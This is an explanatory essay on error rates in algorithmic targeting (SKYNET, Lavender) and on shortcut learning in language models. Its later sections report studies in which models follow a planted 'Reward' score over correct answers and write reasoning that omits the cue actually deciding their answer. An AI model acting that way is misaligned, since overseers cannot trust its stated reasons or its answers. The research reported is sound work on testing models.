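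That would still be 99,000 people out of 55 million. The analysts therefore searched intelligence reports for the word "courier", collected the phone numbers in them, and added the mobile numbers with "interesting" travel patterns as training examples. The false-positive rate fell to 0.008%, or about 4,400 people. If the region had 1,000 such couriers (an invented and probably generous number), finding half of them would give 500 correct flags and 4,400 wrong ones, so about 10% of the flags would be right.

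Even these rates are unreliable. With seven couriers, finding one more or one fewer changes the sensitivity by 14 percentage points. The new labels were also imprecise, because a report that contains the word "courier" may also give the number of the courier's landlord. The analysts kept only numbers with unusual travel, which favoured examples that already looked like what the model was searching for. A second measure, based on how high the hidden couriers ranked, got slightly worse.

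When the NSA ran the improved model on all 55 million phones, 21 of the 500 highest scorers were "tasked", meaning already under surveillance. Random selection would be expected to include fewer than one. The analysts took this as a sign that they were "on the right track". The result shows that the model picked out people the agency already suspected far more often than chance would, but it does not show that those suspicions were right, and nothing was known about the other 479 people.

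One slide names Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, as the probable owner of the highest-scoring phone among those that had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore. The slide labels him a member of al-Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood, and also lists him as working for Al Jazeera. Zaidan denied belonging to either group. The Intercept (2015), which first reported the slide, explains that he had covered the Taliban and al-Qaeda throughout his career and had interviewed Osama bin Laden.

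A reporter on that subject has to travel to some of the same places as a courier, so his work could explain his score. The NSA's test was very unlikely to reveal this problem, because a random sample of Pakistani phones contains almost no such reporters. If 1,000 of the 55 million people had similar jobs, the model could flag all of them and its overall false-positive rate would rise by less than 0.002 percentage points.

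As emptywheel notes, however, Zaidan was already a target, so SKYNET had only identified him again. A person may have made the same mistaken inference when first listing him, or the agency may have had evidence that it has not published. No slide links a SKYNET score to a drone strike, and according to Dawn's *Al Jazeera's Islamabad journalist put on US watch list*, US officials declined to explain why they had listed him or how they used SKYNET's results.

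### What officers said about Lavender

Most of what the public knows about Lavender comes from six Israeli intelligence officers who spoke anonymously to +972 Magazine. All had served in the Gaza war and had worked with AI-generated targets. They said the army had previously bombed only senior commanders in their homes, and an officer had to build the case against each one by hand. After the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023, the army made every member of Hamas's military wing a target, which meant tens of thousands of people, many of whom Israel had never tracked. "We didn't know who the junior operatives were," said a senior officer whom the magazine calls B. The training data may also have been unrepresentative, since the fighters Israel knew best were probably not typical of the junior ones it now wanted to find.

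Lavender rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100, the officers said, and at its peak it marked 37,000 people as suspected militants. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had selected and judged it 90% accurate. The army then let officers adopt the lists without examining the raw intelligence or asking why the software had chosen someone. Officers still had to check only that the target was a man, because the armed groups have no women in their military wings. B., who said he had "zero added value as a human", spent about 20 seconds on each name, so automation bias could easily have affected his decisions.

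Checking the target's sex removes some errors. In the invented population with *f* at 1%, if half of the 9,700 people wrongly flagged are women, the check leaves 4,850 wrongly flagged and raises the share of correct flags from 74% to 85%. But it can't clear a man whom the software has flagged by mistake, and the officers described several ways this happens.

| People wrongly flagged | Likely source of the error | What could have caught it |
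|---|---|---|
| Police and civil defence workers | Training labels that counted them as Hamas operatives | Correcting the labels and retraining |
| Militants' relatives | A shortcut from similar communication patterns to membership | Evidence of what the person himself does |
| People with the same name and nickname as a fighter | Record linkage by name | A birth date or identity number |
| People using a fighter's old phone | An outdated link between phone and owner | A fresh check of who uses the phone |

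The evidence of bad labels comes from a source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender. He said the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers and employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry in the training data. He warned that this would make the system more likely to pick out civilians when the army applied it to the general population.

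According to B., most of Lavender's mistakes came from phones that a suspect had given to his son, his older brother or "just a random man". If the phone changed hands before the scoring, the fighter's pattern of use counted toward the new user's score. If it changed hands afterwards, the name on the list could be correct and would have passed a sample check, but anyone tracking the phone would have found the wrong man.

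The officers said the army usually attacked these suspects at home, after tracking software signalled that they had arrived. Two said the army accepted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior operative, so one wrong flag could lead to the death of a whole family.

### What the 10% figure measures

Since the staff drew their sample from people Lavender had selected, the 10% is most naturally read as the share of flags that were wrong. That would mean about 3,700 wrong flags out of 37,000. A commentary from the Lieber Institute at West Point, the US military academy, likewise interprets the figure to mean that Lavender may have misidentified thousands of civilians. Sampling error matters little here. If the sample had 300 names, the true share of wrong flags would probably lie between 7% and 13%.

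The reviewers' definition of a correct identification matters much more. +972 Magazine describes the sample as a test of "affiliation with Hamas", but treats the remaining 10% as people outside Hamas's military wing. Suppose 70 of every 100 people flagged are fighters, 20 are police or civil defence workers, and 10 have no connection with Hamas. The list is 90% accurate if reviewers check for affiliation, but 70% accurate if they check for fighters. Yahoo's *Israeli Military Using AI to Select Targets in Gaza* (2024) says that at least 10% of targets had "no possible association" with Hamas, although the officers had said that some of those wrongly marked were loosely connected to militant groups. Yahoo notes that it is unclear how the army ran its checks.

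The figure also applies only to the threshold in use when the staff took the sample. B. said that on days when they ran out of targets "we attacked at a lower threshold", and that at times a broader definition of a Hamas operative included police and civil defence staff. In the invented population, a lower threshold might raise *s* from 90% to 95% and *f* from 0.31% to 2%. This would add 1,500 members and about 16,400 other people to the list, so only about one in twelve of the people added would be a member.

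Some of the officers defended the method. One argued that in a war there is no time to investigate every junior suspect. B. said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. His point about human judgement is fair, but nobody has published how often officers misidentified people when they worked by hand under the same pressure, which would be needed to settle it. Even a method with a lower error rate can cause more deaths by mistake if it makes thousands of extra attacks possible.

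The officers also disagree about how long this went on. One said that the mass bombing of junior suspects lasted only a week or two and stopped mainly to save bombs. But others said that approval to rely on Lavender's lists came about two weeks into the war, and one said that the army began tracking everyone on them only some weeks later. Without firm dates, nobody can estimate how many people died because of a Lavender score.

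### What later reporting has added

In September 2026 Abraham and Rachel Szor released a documentary about the bombing. *‘NAZA’* (Abraham and Szor, 2026) introduces it as the testimony of those responsible. *The language of extermination* (Kampmark, 2026), an opinion piece, says the film interviews 24 military and intelligence personnel, all anonymous. One described the goal as "quantity, not quality". The film adds many more witnesses, but they may overlap with those in the original investigation, which Abraham also reported, so the film is weaker confirmation than a separate inquiry would be.

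*Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (Ben Daniel, 2026) gives further evidence of the pressure for targets that B. described. It repeats an Israeli newspaper's account of a cabinet meeting about 48 hours into the war. When the chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, reported 1,500 targets struck, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it was not 5,000, and Halevi replied that the army did not have that many approved targets. By 10 November, the army said it had attacked 15,000. Ben Daniel, who is strongly critical of the war, concludes that AI closed the gap. The total alone cannot show this, because it does not separate Lavender's names from targets that other tools or analysts had found.

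A rough base rate is also now available. +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians* describes a military intelligence database, whose existence the army confirmed, naming 47,653 people considered active in the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, or about 2% of Gaza's 2.3 million people. With *s* at 90% and *f* at 1%, about 66% of flags would be right, compared with 74% in the invented population. If the army used Lavender's scores to compile the database, the number is not an independent count of fighters. The 83% in the title does not measure misidentification either, since it also includes civilians who died beside a correctly identified fighter.

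### The Israeli military's reply

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) deny most of this. In a 2024 reply to the Guardian, the IDF said it has no AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist", and that Lavender is only a database for cross-referencing intelligence. In a longer statement, last updated on 19 October 2026, the IDF (2024) says that an entry in Lavender cannot be the sole basis for identifying a target. According to the statement, an analyst must make the identification, an authorised intelligence officer must approve it, and an operational commander decides whether to strike. Ben Kimon (2026), in *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film*, lists further denials, including a denial that any directive ever automatically approved a fixed number of civilian deaths.

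Much of this reply is about what the rules require, while the officers described what they did. Both accounts can be accurate if a directive required an independent examination and officers under pressure did a 20-second check instead.

The two sides contradict each other more directly on whether the army scores people at all. +972 Magazine obtained footage of a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University by the head of Unit 8200's data science and AI centre. He described a system that detects "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants, and said, "We rank the results and determine the threshold." He also stressed that people make the final decisions. The lecture is good evidence that the army had a scoring system, because a serving commander was praising it. The magazine does not quote him as naming Lavender, so the military could still say he meant a different tool.

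i24NEWS's *The tragic consequences of war do not justify distorting the facts* (2026) reports that the military also criticizes the film for relying on anonymous, uncorroborated testimony from junior staff. An official told i24NEWS that targeting has seven stages and that the interviewees had worked only in the first. This is a reasonable objection to what they say about later decisions, such as how many civilian deaths a commander would accept. It is a much weaker objection to their account of identification, which happens in the early stage where they worked. Later stages would have corrected a wrong name only if someone there re-examined the evidence.

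Outsiders cannot settle the dispute. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, accepts that nobody can fully judge the claims without access to the systems, but finds that the evidence points to speed more than accuracy. Human Rights Watch (2024) concluded that four digital tools used in Gaza rely on faulty data and inexact approximations. In *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), the German site netzpolitik.org interviews Taylor Woodcock and Rainer Rehak about an analysis that found Lavender in breach of international humanitarian law. None of these publications includes Lavender's training data, its feature weights or the worksheets from the sample check.

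Investigators could answer most of the open questions from the army's logs, which should record each person's score, the threshold that applied that day, what else the analyst opened before approving the name, and how long the review took. They could then draw a random sample of the people attacked and establish from independent evidence who was a fighter, using a definition fixed beforehand.

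## How language models learn and use shortcuts

Outsiders cannot examine Lavender's training data, so they cannot tell which of its errors came from a learned shortcut. Language models are easier to study because researchers can choose the training examples, or change one detail of a question and see whether the answer changes. Most of these experiments use quizzes or everyday questions, and none tests a deployed targeting system. But they show how a model comes to depend on a cue and why ordinary tests miss that dependence.

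### Why training favours a cue

Suppose a developer trains a model to sort 200 invented reports about buildings into military and civilian, with 100 of each. The word "barracks" appears in 95 of the military reports and in 5 of the civilian ones, which describe schools and clinics in former barracks. The model could sort the reports by that word alone.

| Reports | Number | Sorted correctly by the word alone |
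|---|---|---|
| Military, with "barracks" | 95 | 95 |
| Civilian, without it | 95 | 95 |
| Military, without it | 5 | 0 |
| Civilian, with it | 5 | 0 |
| All | 200 | 190 (95%) |

The rule is 95% accurate overall but wrong about every school in an old barracks. A new test set from the same source would again show about 95% accuracy. If only 100 of 2,000 reports were military, half of the model's flags would be wrong, though its accuracy would still be 95%.

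During training, a program adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to reduce a penalty. The usual penalty for each example is −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gives to the correct label. A model that gives each label a probability of 0.5 has a penalty of 0.69 per report. If it learns to use only the word and gives 0.95 to whichever label the word suggests, the average penalty falls to 0.20. The word is also quick to learn, because the same small change to the weights helps with 190 reports. Working out a building's purpose requires combining many details, each of which may appear in only a few reports.

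The ten exceptions now account for about three-quarters of the remaining penalty, so training keeps pushing the model to get them right. But the model can do that without learning the intended rule, either by memorising the ten reports or by learning a second cue, such as the word "pupils" for the schools. Neither would help with a new report about a museum in an old barracks.

### Word overlap and the HANS test

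Models that judge whether one sentence follows from another have used a shortcut of this kind. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" contains every word of "The doctor paid the actor", but does not imply it. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models treated shared words as a sign that the second sentence followed from the first. In a standard training set, 2,158 examples supported that rule and only 261 contradicted it. About half of the contradicting examples had a negative word such as "not" in the first sentence only, so a model could handle them by learning a second shortcut about negation.

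To test this, they built HANS, a set of 30,000 sentence pairs. The overlap rule gives the right answer for half of them and the wrong answer for the other half. HANS covers three versions of the rule, in which the second sentence repeats words from the first in any order, as an unbroken run, or as a complete clause. They trained four models on the standard set, including Google's BERT, which was one of the best models available at the time.

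All four models did well on the ordinary test. On HANS, they were almost always right where overlap gave the right answer, but mostly scored below 10% where it gave the wrong answer, compared with 50% for guessing. BERT scored 0% on pairs that swapped the subject and the object. Other research had shown that BERT could tell subjects from objects, so McCoy and colleagues blamed its failure largely on the training examples. Adding HANS-like examples to the training set reduced the problem.

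### Six shortcuts in 2024

By 2024 much larger models had replaced BERT. In *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested eight of them on six shortcuts. Three came from HANS, and for the other three they altered ordinary questions in ways that should not affect the answer. They added a true but irrelevant statement such as "and green is not red", repeated a phrase such as "red is red" five times, or used a program to rewrite the first sentence in biblical English.

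The table gives accuracy without examples in the prompt. The three overlap rows include only pairs where the overlap rule gives the wrong answer.

| Test | GPT-4 | Gemini-Pro | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered questions | 85.6% | 76.2% | 57.7% |
| Overlap: words in any order | 100.0% | 97.7% | 40.7% |
| Overlap: unbroken run | 73.5% | 48.6% | 53.8% |
| Overlap: complete clause | 80.0% | 47.2% | 34.9% |
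| Added negation | 54.3% | 53.1% | 52.4% |
| Repeated phrase | 67.4% | 56.2% | 53.9% |
| Biblical style | 70.0% | 62.5% | 52.7% |

GPT-4 no longer made the simplest overlap error, but adding an irrelevant "not" lowered its accuracy by 31 percentage points. The test with sentences rewritten in a biblical style is less reliable, since the rewriting program may have changed what some of them meant. When Yuan and colleagues asked the models how confident they were, the answers were rarely below 60%. The models' stated confidence exceeded their accuracy by more on the shortcut tests than on the unaltered questions.

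Newer models vary widely. Google's small Gemma 3 1B scored 52.3% on HANS, close to guessing, in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026). The baseline models in *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) judged that the second sentence followed in 94.7% of HANS pairs, although it does in only half. But on the related task of judging whether a syllogism is logically valid, six models scored above 95% in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025). The best, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 99.6%, while some weaker models seemed to rely more on whether the conclusion sounded plausible. New tests are more informative than HANS, which has been public since 2019 and may have been in a recent model's training data.

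### Pretraining, fine-tuning and the prompt

A language model can acquire a shortcut at several stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next word across a large collection of text. Most sentences about barracks are also about soldiers, so it may associate the two before anyone gives it a labelled report. It can also form associations with a personal name this way. In fine-tuning, developers train the model further on a smaller set of examples for one task, such as the 200 reports. A user can also put a few worked examples in the prompt. These do not change the model's weights, but it may continue any pattern it finds in them. If an analyst pastes in six labelled reports and only the military ones mention barracks, the model may classify the seventh by that word.

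The shortcut that HANS exposed came from fine-tuning, because BERT learned to judge whether one sentence implies another only at that stage. Yuan and colleagues found that adding three ordinary examples to the prompt lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy on the complete-clause test from 40% to 9%. It also led a smaller model, ChatGLM3-6B, to classify the second sentence as following from the first in every overlap pair. They suggest that the models picked up biases from the examples. But three examples are very few to learn a rule from, so the examples may instead have triggered a bias the models already had.

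Developers also train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful behaviour. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) describes agents that could search the web or run code. During training, the researchers added an irrelevant tag to factual questions, for which searching was useful. When they later put the same tag on maths problems, unnecessary searches rose by 39.2 points on one set. The reverse experiment showed that a model does not always learn a shortcut that an uneven dataset makes possible. Researchers put a code-related tag on the maths problems used in training, but it had almost no effect when added to factual questions, although the tag was just as unevenly distributed. During training the agents had improved steadily on factual questions but hardly at all on maths, which may explain the difference.

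### Sentence structure as a sign of subject matter

Language models can also use a sentence's grammatical form as a cue. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three sizes of the open model OLMo-2 on 21,606 examples built from facts in Wikipedia. They gave each type of fact its own grammatical pattern. For example, they might link a place to its country with the phrase "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with". They then tested the models on the same types of fact, written in patterns taken from other types.

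The largest model, with 13 billion parameters, completed 94% of the facts correctly in the usual grammatical pattern but only 40% in a borrowed one. The smallest, with 1 billion, completed 93% and 42%. When the researchers replaced key words with their opposites but kept the grammar, the largest model still gave the original answer 93% of the time, so the grammatical pattern seems to have mattered more than the meaning.

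When random words replaced those in a question but kept its grammatical pattern, the models that Shaib and colleagues had fine-tuned gave the original answer only 13% to 24% of the time. Their paper opens with a less typical example, a model that answers "France" to the nonsense question "Quickly sit Paris clouded?".

Shaib and colleagues looked for the same weakness in finished models by asking them to classify the sentiment of short texts. With reworded instructions, GPT-4o's accuracy was 69% for familiar patterns and 36% for unfamiliar ones, while Llama 4 Maverick scored 33% on both. This evidence is weaker because the researchers could not confirm that GPT-4o had trained on these patterns, and they counted a pattern as familiar if the model had already answered correctly with it. Any model that is less accurate with some wordings than others would also show a drop on this measure.

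Military reports follow fixed formats, so a model trained on them could learn to associate a format with hostile activity. Whether any model has done so is unknown.

### Reliable metadata

In the barracks example, ten reports contradict the cue. Jia and Wu (2026), in *Correct Labels Are Not Enough*, studied what happens when no training example does. They fine-tuned three open models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, on 8,000 multiple-choice questions that test common sense, all with correct answers. Every option had a made-up score beside it, "(Reward: 5)" for the correct option and "(Reward: 0)" for the rest. After training, they moved the 5 to a wrong option.

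The models chose that wrong option 97% to 100% of the time, compared with 12% to 16% for models trained on the same questions without scores. Models trained with the nonsense word "Florp" instead of "Reward" became just as dependent on the score.

When Jia and Wu removed the scores, the models still answered 72% to 78% of the questions correctly on average. They had learned the task, but they followed the score whenever there was one. A test without scores would therefore not reveal this reliance on them.

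Models depended more on the score when it was more reliable in training. In an experiment with science questions, a model followed a misleading score 5% of the time if the score had marked the right answer in half of the training examples, and 95% of the time if it had done so in all of them. With maths questions, dependence rose most steeply when the score was right in roughly 86% to 94% of training examples. A cue as reliable as "barracks" would be just above that range, though the range depends on the model and the task.

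Telling models to ignore the scores had little effect. Two models given this instruction still followed the misleading score 97% and 100% of the time, though Jia and Wu tried only one wording. One model also followed star ratings and quality labels that had not appeared in its training.

The category code in a target record resembles these scores. It usually agrees with the other evidence about a building, so a model fine-tuned on past records could learn to repeat the code. A counterfactual test that changed only the code would reveal this, but a test that removed the codes would not.

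The fine-tuning may have strengthened an existing tendency. One model trained only on general instructions, without any scores, followed the misleading score on 59.7% of questions. Jia and Wu suggest that practice on questions without scores suppresses this tendency, and that training with scores undoes that effect. They did not run the same test on the original models, which could have shown whether the tendency existed before fine-tuning.

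### Hidden constraints

Outsiders cannot retrain most commercial models, so they have to vary the questions. A question that spread online in February 2026 asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models recommended walking. The short distance is a surface cue that usually favours walking, but the question has a hidden constraint, which is that the car has to be at the car wash.

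A model that answers "drive" may have recognised the constraint, or it may favour driving in general. In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguished these possibilities by asking a second question without the constraint, such as whether to walk or drive to the car wash to buy a gift card. They wrote 100 pairs of everyday questions, with the two questions in each pair differing in one fact, such as whether someone had to move a couch or a lamp. Human raters confirmed that the change reversed the sensible choice.

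Researchers tested July 2026 versions of ten models. They measured how often each model chose the action a constraint required, both when the constraint applied, *p*(active), and after it was removed, *p*(removed). Each model's score was *p*(active) − *p*(removed), so a model that always says "drive" when "drive" is the required action scores 1 − 1 = 0.

| | *p*(active) | *p*(removed) | Difference |
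|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.876 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.816 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.610 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.410 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.867 |

Claude Opus 4.6 ranked first when only questions with a constraint counted, but fourth when questions without one counted too. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored slightly above the human raters, and the other nine models scored below them. The human score is probably inflated, because Li and colleagues kept only questions on which the raters mostly agreed. Testing only one type of case can also mislead in targeting, because a model that called every building protected would get full marks on a test made up entirely of schools.

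The models still had the most trouble with constraints like the one in the car wash example, where an object has to be at the destination. They chose the required action in 73% of those cases, compared with at least 92% for every other type of constraint.

Li and colleagues also measured how strongly seven open models favoured walking to a car wash and to a coffee shop as the distance rose from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. The preference for walking faded with distance in much the same way for both destinations, even though washing the car requires taking it there at any distance. The need for the car only shifted the whole curve towards driving, and for six of the seven models the shift was too small to produce the right answer at 100 metres.

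The seventh model, GPT-OSS-120B, correctly preferred driving to the car wash. But distance affected its answers too, and it only weakly preferred walking to a coffee shop 10 metres away. Asking only the car wash question once would have given the false impression that the model had reasoned about the constraint. These tests do not show whether the models learned to rely on distance in pretraining or later.

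### Why stated reasons can omit the cue

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this reasoning may not reveal the cues they use. Ordinary training rewards a model for producing likely text and does not require the answer to depend on the stated reasons. The barracks model might write that a site has a perimeter wall and a vehicle park, both typical of military bases. These statements could be true, and analysts write similar ones. Yet if removing the word "barracks" changed the verdict and removing the wall did not, the explanation would have left out the deciding cue. Analysts' reports seldom cite the appearance of a certain word as evidence that a building is military, so a model that imitates them is unlikely to do so either.

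Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, studied how this separation develops. They trained very small models on arithmetic problems with one written step between the question and the answer. For example, the question 2 × 9 − 19 is followed by the step 18 − 19 and the answer 96. The numbers run from 0 to 96 and wrap around, so −1 becomes 96. In some training examples, they put a random number into the question or the written step but kept the original correct answer.

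After training, they changed the written step to see whether the answer would change to match. If it did, the model was using the step. If the answer stayed the same, the model was answering from the question alone.

Models trained on written reasoning steps with few errors used those steps to reach their answers. Above a certain error rate, they kept writing the steps but stopped using them, because they could predict the answer better directly from the question. In one experiment, 1% of the questions and 10% of the steps contained errors. The model used its steps early in training, went through a mixed phase, and finally ignored them, so more training made its explanations less informative.

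Wang and colleagues then included arithmetic problems in which one number was often enough to determine the answer. For example, if the last operation is multiplication by zero, the answer is always zero. They conclude that such shortcuts make a model's written reasoning less faithful. They also cite earlier research on full-sized language models, in which a hint that a famous professor favoured one option led the model to choose it and the model then justified its choice on other grounds.

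Results from these tiny models don't show how often commercial ones give unfaithful reasons. Wang and colleagues also did not test reinforcement learning, which developers now use to train models to reason. Their results do show that stated reasons can be faithful under some conditions, so not all stated reasons should be dismissed. Yuan and colleagues found contradictions in more than half of the explanations from most of their models. That share may be too high, because their automatic checker counted an explanation as contradictory if it estimated more than a one-in-three chance that any two steps conflicted.

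### Larger models and longer reasoning

Larger models and models that reason in steps might rely less on shortcuts, though the evidence on reasoning is mixed. A larger model contains more information about the world and can learn exceptions without losing the general rule, and one that reasons in steps has a chance to infer that the car must be at the car wash. GPT-4 scored 100% on a kind of overlap question that BERT had mostly failed. When Yuan and colleagues told models to think step by step, GPT-4's score on the complete-clause test rose from 80% to 94%, and Llama 2 13B's rose from 1% to 42%. But GPT-4's score on the unbroken-run test fell from 74% to 61%.

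Making models larger has not reliably reduced their use of shortcuts. Yuan and colleagues report that larger Llama 2 models relied more on shortcuts, but this was clear only when the prompt included examples. With examples, accuracy on overlap in any order fell from 75% for the 7-billion-parameter model to 49% for the 13-billion model and 4% for the 70-billion model. Without examples, the largest model did slightly better than the smallest on all three overlap tests. Shaib and colleagues found no improvement with size, although their largest model was small by current standards. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) reports that even frontier models reached some correct answers to hard science questions by invalid shortcuts, and that their scores fell by varying amounts when the researchers blocked these shortcuts.

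The benefit of longer reasoning also depends on the task. On the paired everyday questions, telling four models to think step by step changed their difference scores by no more than 0.013. Some of them already reason before answering, so the instruction may have added little. Telling the models to imagine that the most obvious resource in the question was unavailable lowered DeepSeek R1's score from 0.84 to about 0.53, because the model then applied constraints that were not in the question.

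Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, looked for tasks where longer reasoning makes models less accurate. In one, they asked models to count two objects, such as an apple and an orange, but added irrelevant mathematical statements to the question. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning, and right 85% to 90% of the time with long reasoning. When the question contained five distractions, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% in its shortest responses to 30% in its longest. That drop did not appear when the researchers set the length of the reasoning themselves, so the extra length may not have caused the errors. R1 may have written more on questions it was already likely to get wrong.

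In a second task, the models predicted students' grades. When they reasoned for longer, some of them moved from sensible assumptions to features that only seemed relevant. Gema and colleagues largely corrected this by putting examples in the prompt, although examples had often made models worse in Yuan and colleagues' tests. This is probably because the grade examples showed which features mattered, while ordinary sentence pairs tend to support the overlap rule. Longer reasoning did no harm on standard arithmetic tests.

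More capable models are likely to avoid a shortcut when the prompt or their training contains evidence against it. Jia and Wu's training questions contained none, because "answer the question" and "follow the score" always gave the same result. A larger model might still follow the intended rule, since it has learned from other text that a number beside an option is a poor reason to choose that option. Jia and Wu tested no model above 9 billion parameters, so repeating their experiment on a frontier model would be the most direct test.

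## How current models respond to names and target images

Most experiments on shortcuts use puzzles or everyday questions, but researchers have also tested recent models on names and the appearance of buildings, two cues that matter in targeting. A name can bias a model, so that it judges the same report more suspicious with one name than with another. A name can also lead the model to mistake someone for a better-known person of the same name. Recent results are fairly reassuring about bias but less so about mistaken identity.

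### Changing only the name

In a counterfactual test of names, researchers count how often a decision changes between paired cases that differ only in the name. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *When Names Change Verdicts*, built 3,000 pairs of cases from ten fields, including hiring, lending and criminal sentencing. Each case ended in a choice between fixed options, such as whether to recommend a candidate for interview. In a third of the pairs, they changed a name or another sign of identity, such as replacing James Smith with Jamal Washington. In the others, they changed the prestige of a source or the phrasing of a fact. They tested 11 models on about 300 pairs each.

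| What changed | Decisions that changed, on average | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| Name or other sign of identity | 2.2% | 0% to 5% |
| Prestige of a source | 5.8% | 1% to 10% |
| Phrasing | 5.0% | 0% to 10% |

About 5% of decisions also changed when the researchers altered only punctuation or a single synonym, so a new name had no more effect than a trivial edit. This does not rule out a real effect, because each model was tested on only about 100 pairs with a changed identity, and a model that never changed its decision in those pairs could still have a true rate of 3%. The direction of the changes also matters, because trivial edits should push decisions both ways about equally. If a certain kind of name changed only 2% of decisions but always made the person look more dangerous, it would put 200 people at risk on a list of 10,000.

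Prestige had its largest effect in finance, where 22.6% of investment recommendations changed with the source's credentials. In one example, a model recommended buying a company's shares when the analysis came from "JP Morgan's top analyst", but only holding them when the same figures came from an investor's blog. Not every change is a mistake, since a source's track record is relevant when the facts are uncertain. A targeting model with the same tendency would give an intelligence report more weight because of the agency named at the top.

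Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, show that a test of this kind can easily mislead. When they changed the patient's sex in 919 medical questions, DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers, but it also changed 14.1% when they only reworded the questions, so the first figure is not by itself evidence of bias. They also rechecked an earlier finding that models are sensitive to patients' sex and style of writing. Once they allowed for the effect of rewording, only 5 of 120 tests were statistically significant, and about six would be significant by chance at the usual 5% threshold. Their method can detect bias, since it found a clear gender bias when models guessed people's occupations from short biographies.

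Counting changed decisions also misses smaller shifts. Yang and colleagues point out that if the probability a model gives to "yes" falls from 95% to 85%, the answer is still "yes". In a system that ranks people by score, a shift of that size could move someone across the threshold.

It isn't settled whether current models are biased for or against certain groups. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments, more tightly controlled than earlier work, that found differences only such bias could explain. The experiments were counterbalanced, with each group taking each role equally often, so a habit such as favouring the first person mentioned could not be mistaken for bias.

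### Confusing a name with a more famous one

Models learn most about the people and places that appear most often in their training text. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) tests whether this leads them to choose famous wrong answers. The researchers gave 22 models multiple-choice questions and varied the fame of the wrong options, keeping the question and the right answer the same. In one example, the right answer was Marie de' Medici, but DeepSeek-V2-Lite, a small model from 2024, chose Marguerite of Valois, whose popularity score was nearly three times as high. Both women married Henry IV of France, so the model may have narrowed the answer to his wives and picked the better-known one.

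When the wrong options were as famous as possible, the correlation between a correct answer and the fame of the chosen option was −0.89. The test design produces part of this correlation, because if every wrong option is more famous than the right one, any mistake looks like a preference for fame. The large swings in accuracy when only the wrong options changed are better evidence of such a preference.

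Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) describes a clearer case of mistaken identity caused by a shared name. Without a search tool, models had to identify where photographs were taken. One photograph showed the Stags Head, a pub in Cape Town. Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 matched the name to a more famous Stags Head in New Zealand. Sonnet answered Wellington, while Opus answered Melbourne, which was wrong for both pubs. A stronger model, Mythos 5, used other clues in the picture and correctly chose Cape Town. The two weaker models made the same mistake as the Cedar Star analyst, who matched a name to the wrong building. This is one photograph from a set of 6,000, so it does not show how often shared names cause such errors.

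Models also mistake people's names for other things, much as the Pentagon's search treated "Gay" in *Enola Gay* as a subject rather than part of a name. *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?* (2025) examines real names that differ by one letter from the name of a place, organisation, disease or mineral, such as the surname Adomite, which resembles the mineral name adamite. In tests on about 60,000 sentences, models misclassified or missed such names.

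Other studies found models more cautious. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) tested whether 36 models recognised people from their name, role, employer and field. For 80 authors of a technical document about GPT-5, the models scored no higher than they did for invented people. They generally made vague remarks about the role instead of inventing a biography. However, the researchers had specified which person they meant, whereas a model reading an intercepted message may have only a name.

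In *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026), an AI agent checked whether the original and English versions of 100 names referred to the same person or place. It mostly declined to give a verdict when the name was obscure or several people or places shared it. The few verdicts that disagreed with the reference answers mostly involved namesakes, such as two villages with the same name, where the agent should also have declined.

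Extra information about a person can mislead. *Beyond coauthorship* (2026) had Claude Haiku and Claude Sonnet judge whether each of 372 pairs of similar author names belonged to one researcher. The models received both names, the journals each author published in, three paper titles and the surnames of shared co-authors. They agreed on only 42% of the pairs. Sonnet classed 154 pairs as the same person, and Haiku classed 42. Both were at least 80% confident of a match in seven pairs. One of those matches was wrong, between Jeongheon Kim and Jaeik Kim, who have different Korean given names but had worked with the same people. In Takhar, too, analysts seem to have let a man's contacts outweigh his name.

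Anthropic tested models on a similar task, linking social media accounts that belonged to the same invented person. Its best model took about 11 minutes to assess 37,000 words, which an analyst would need about two and a half hours to read. The score combined missed links and false links, so it does not show how often a model attached a stranger's account to a suspect. The posts were also artificial and sometimes repetitive.

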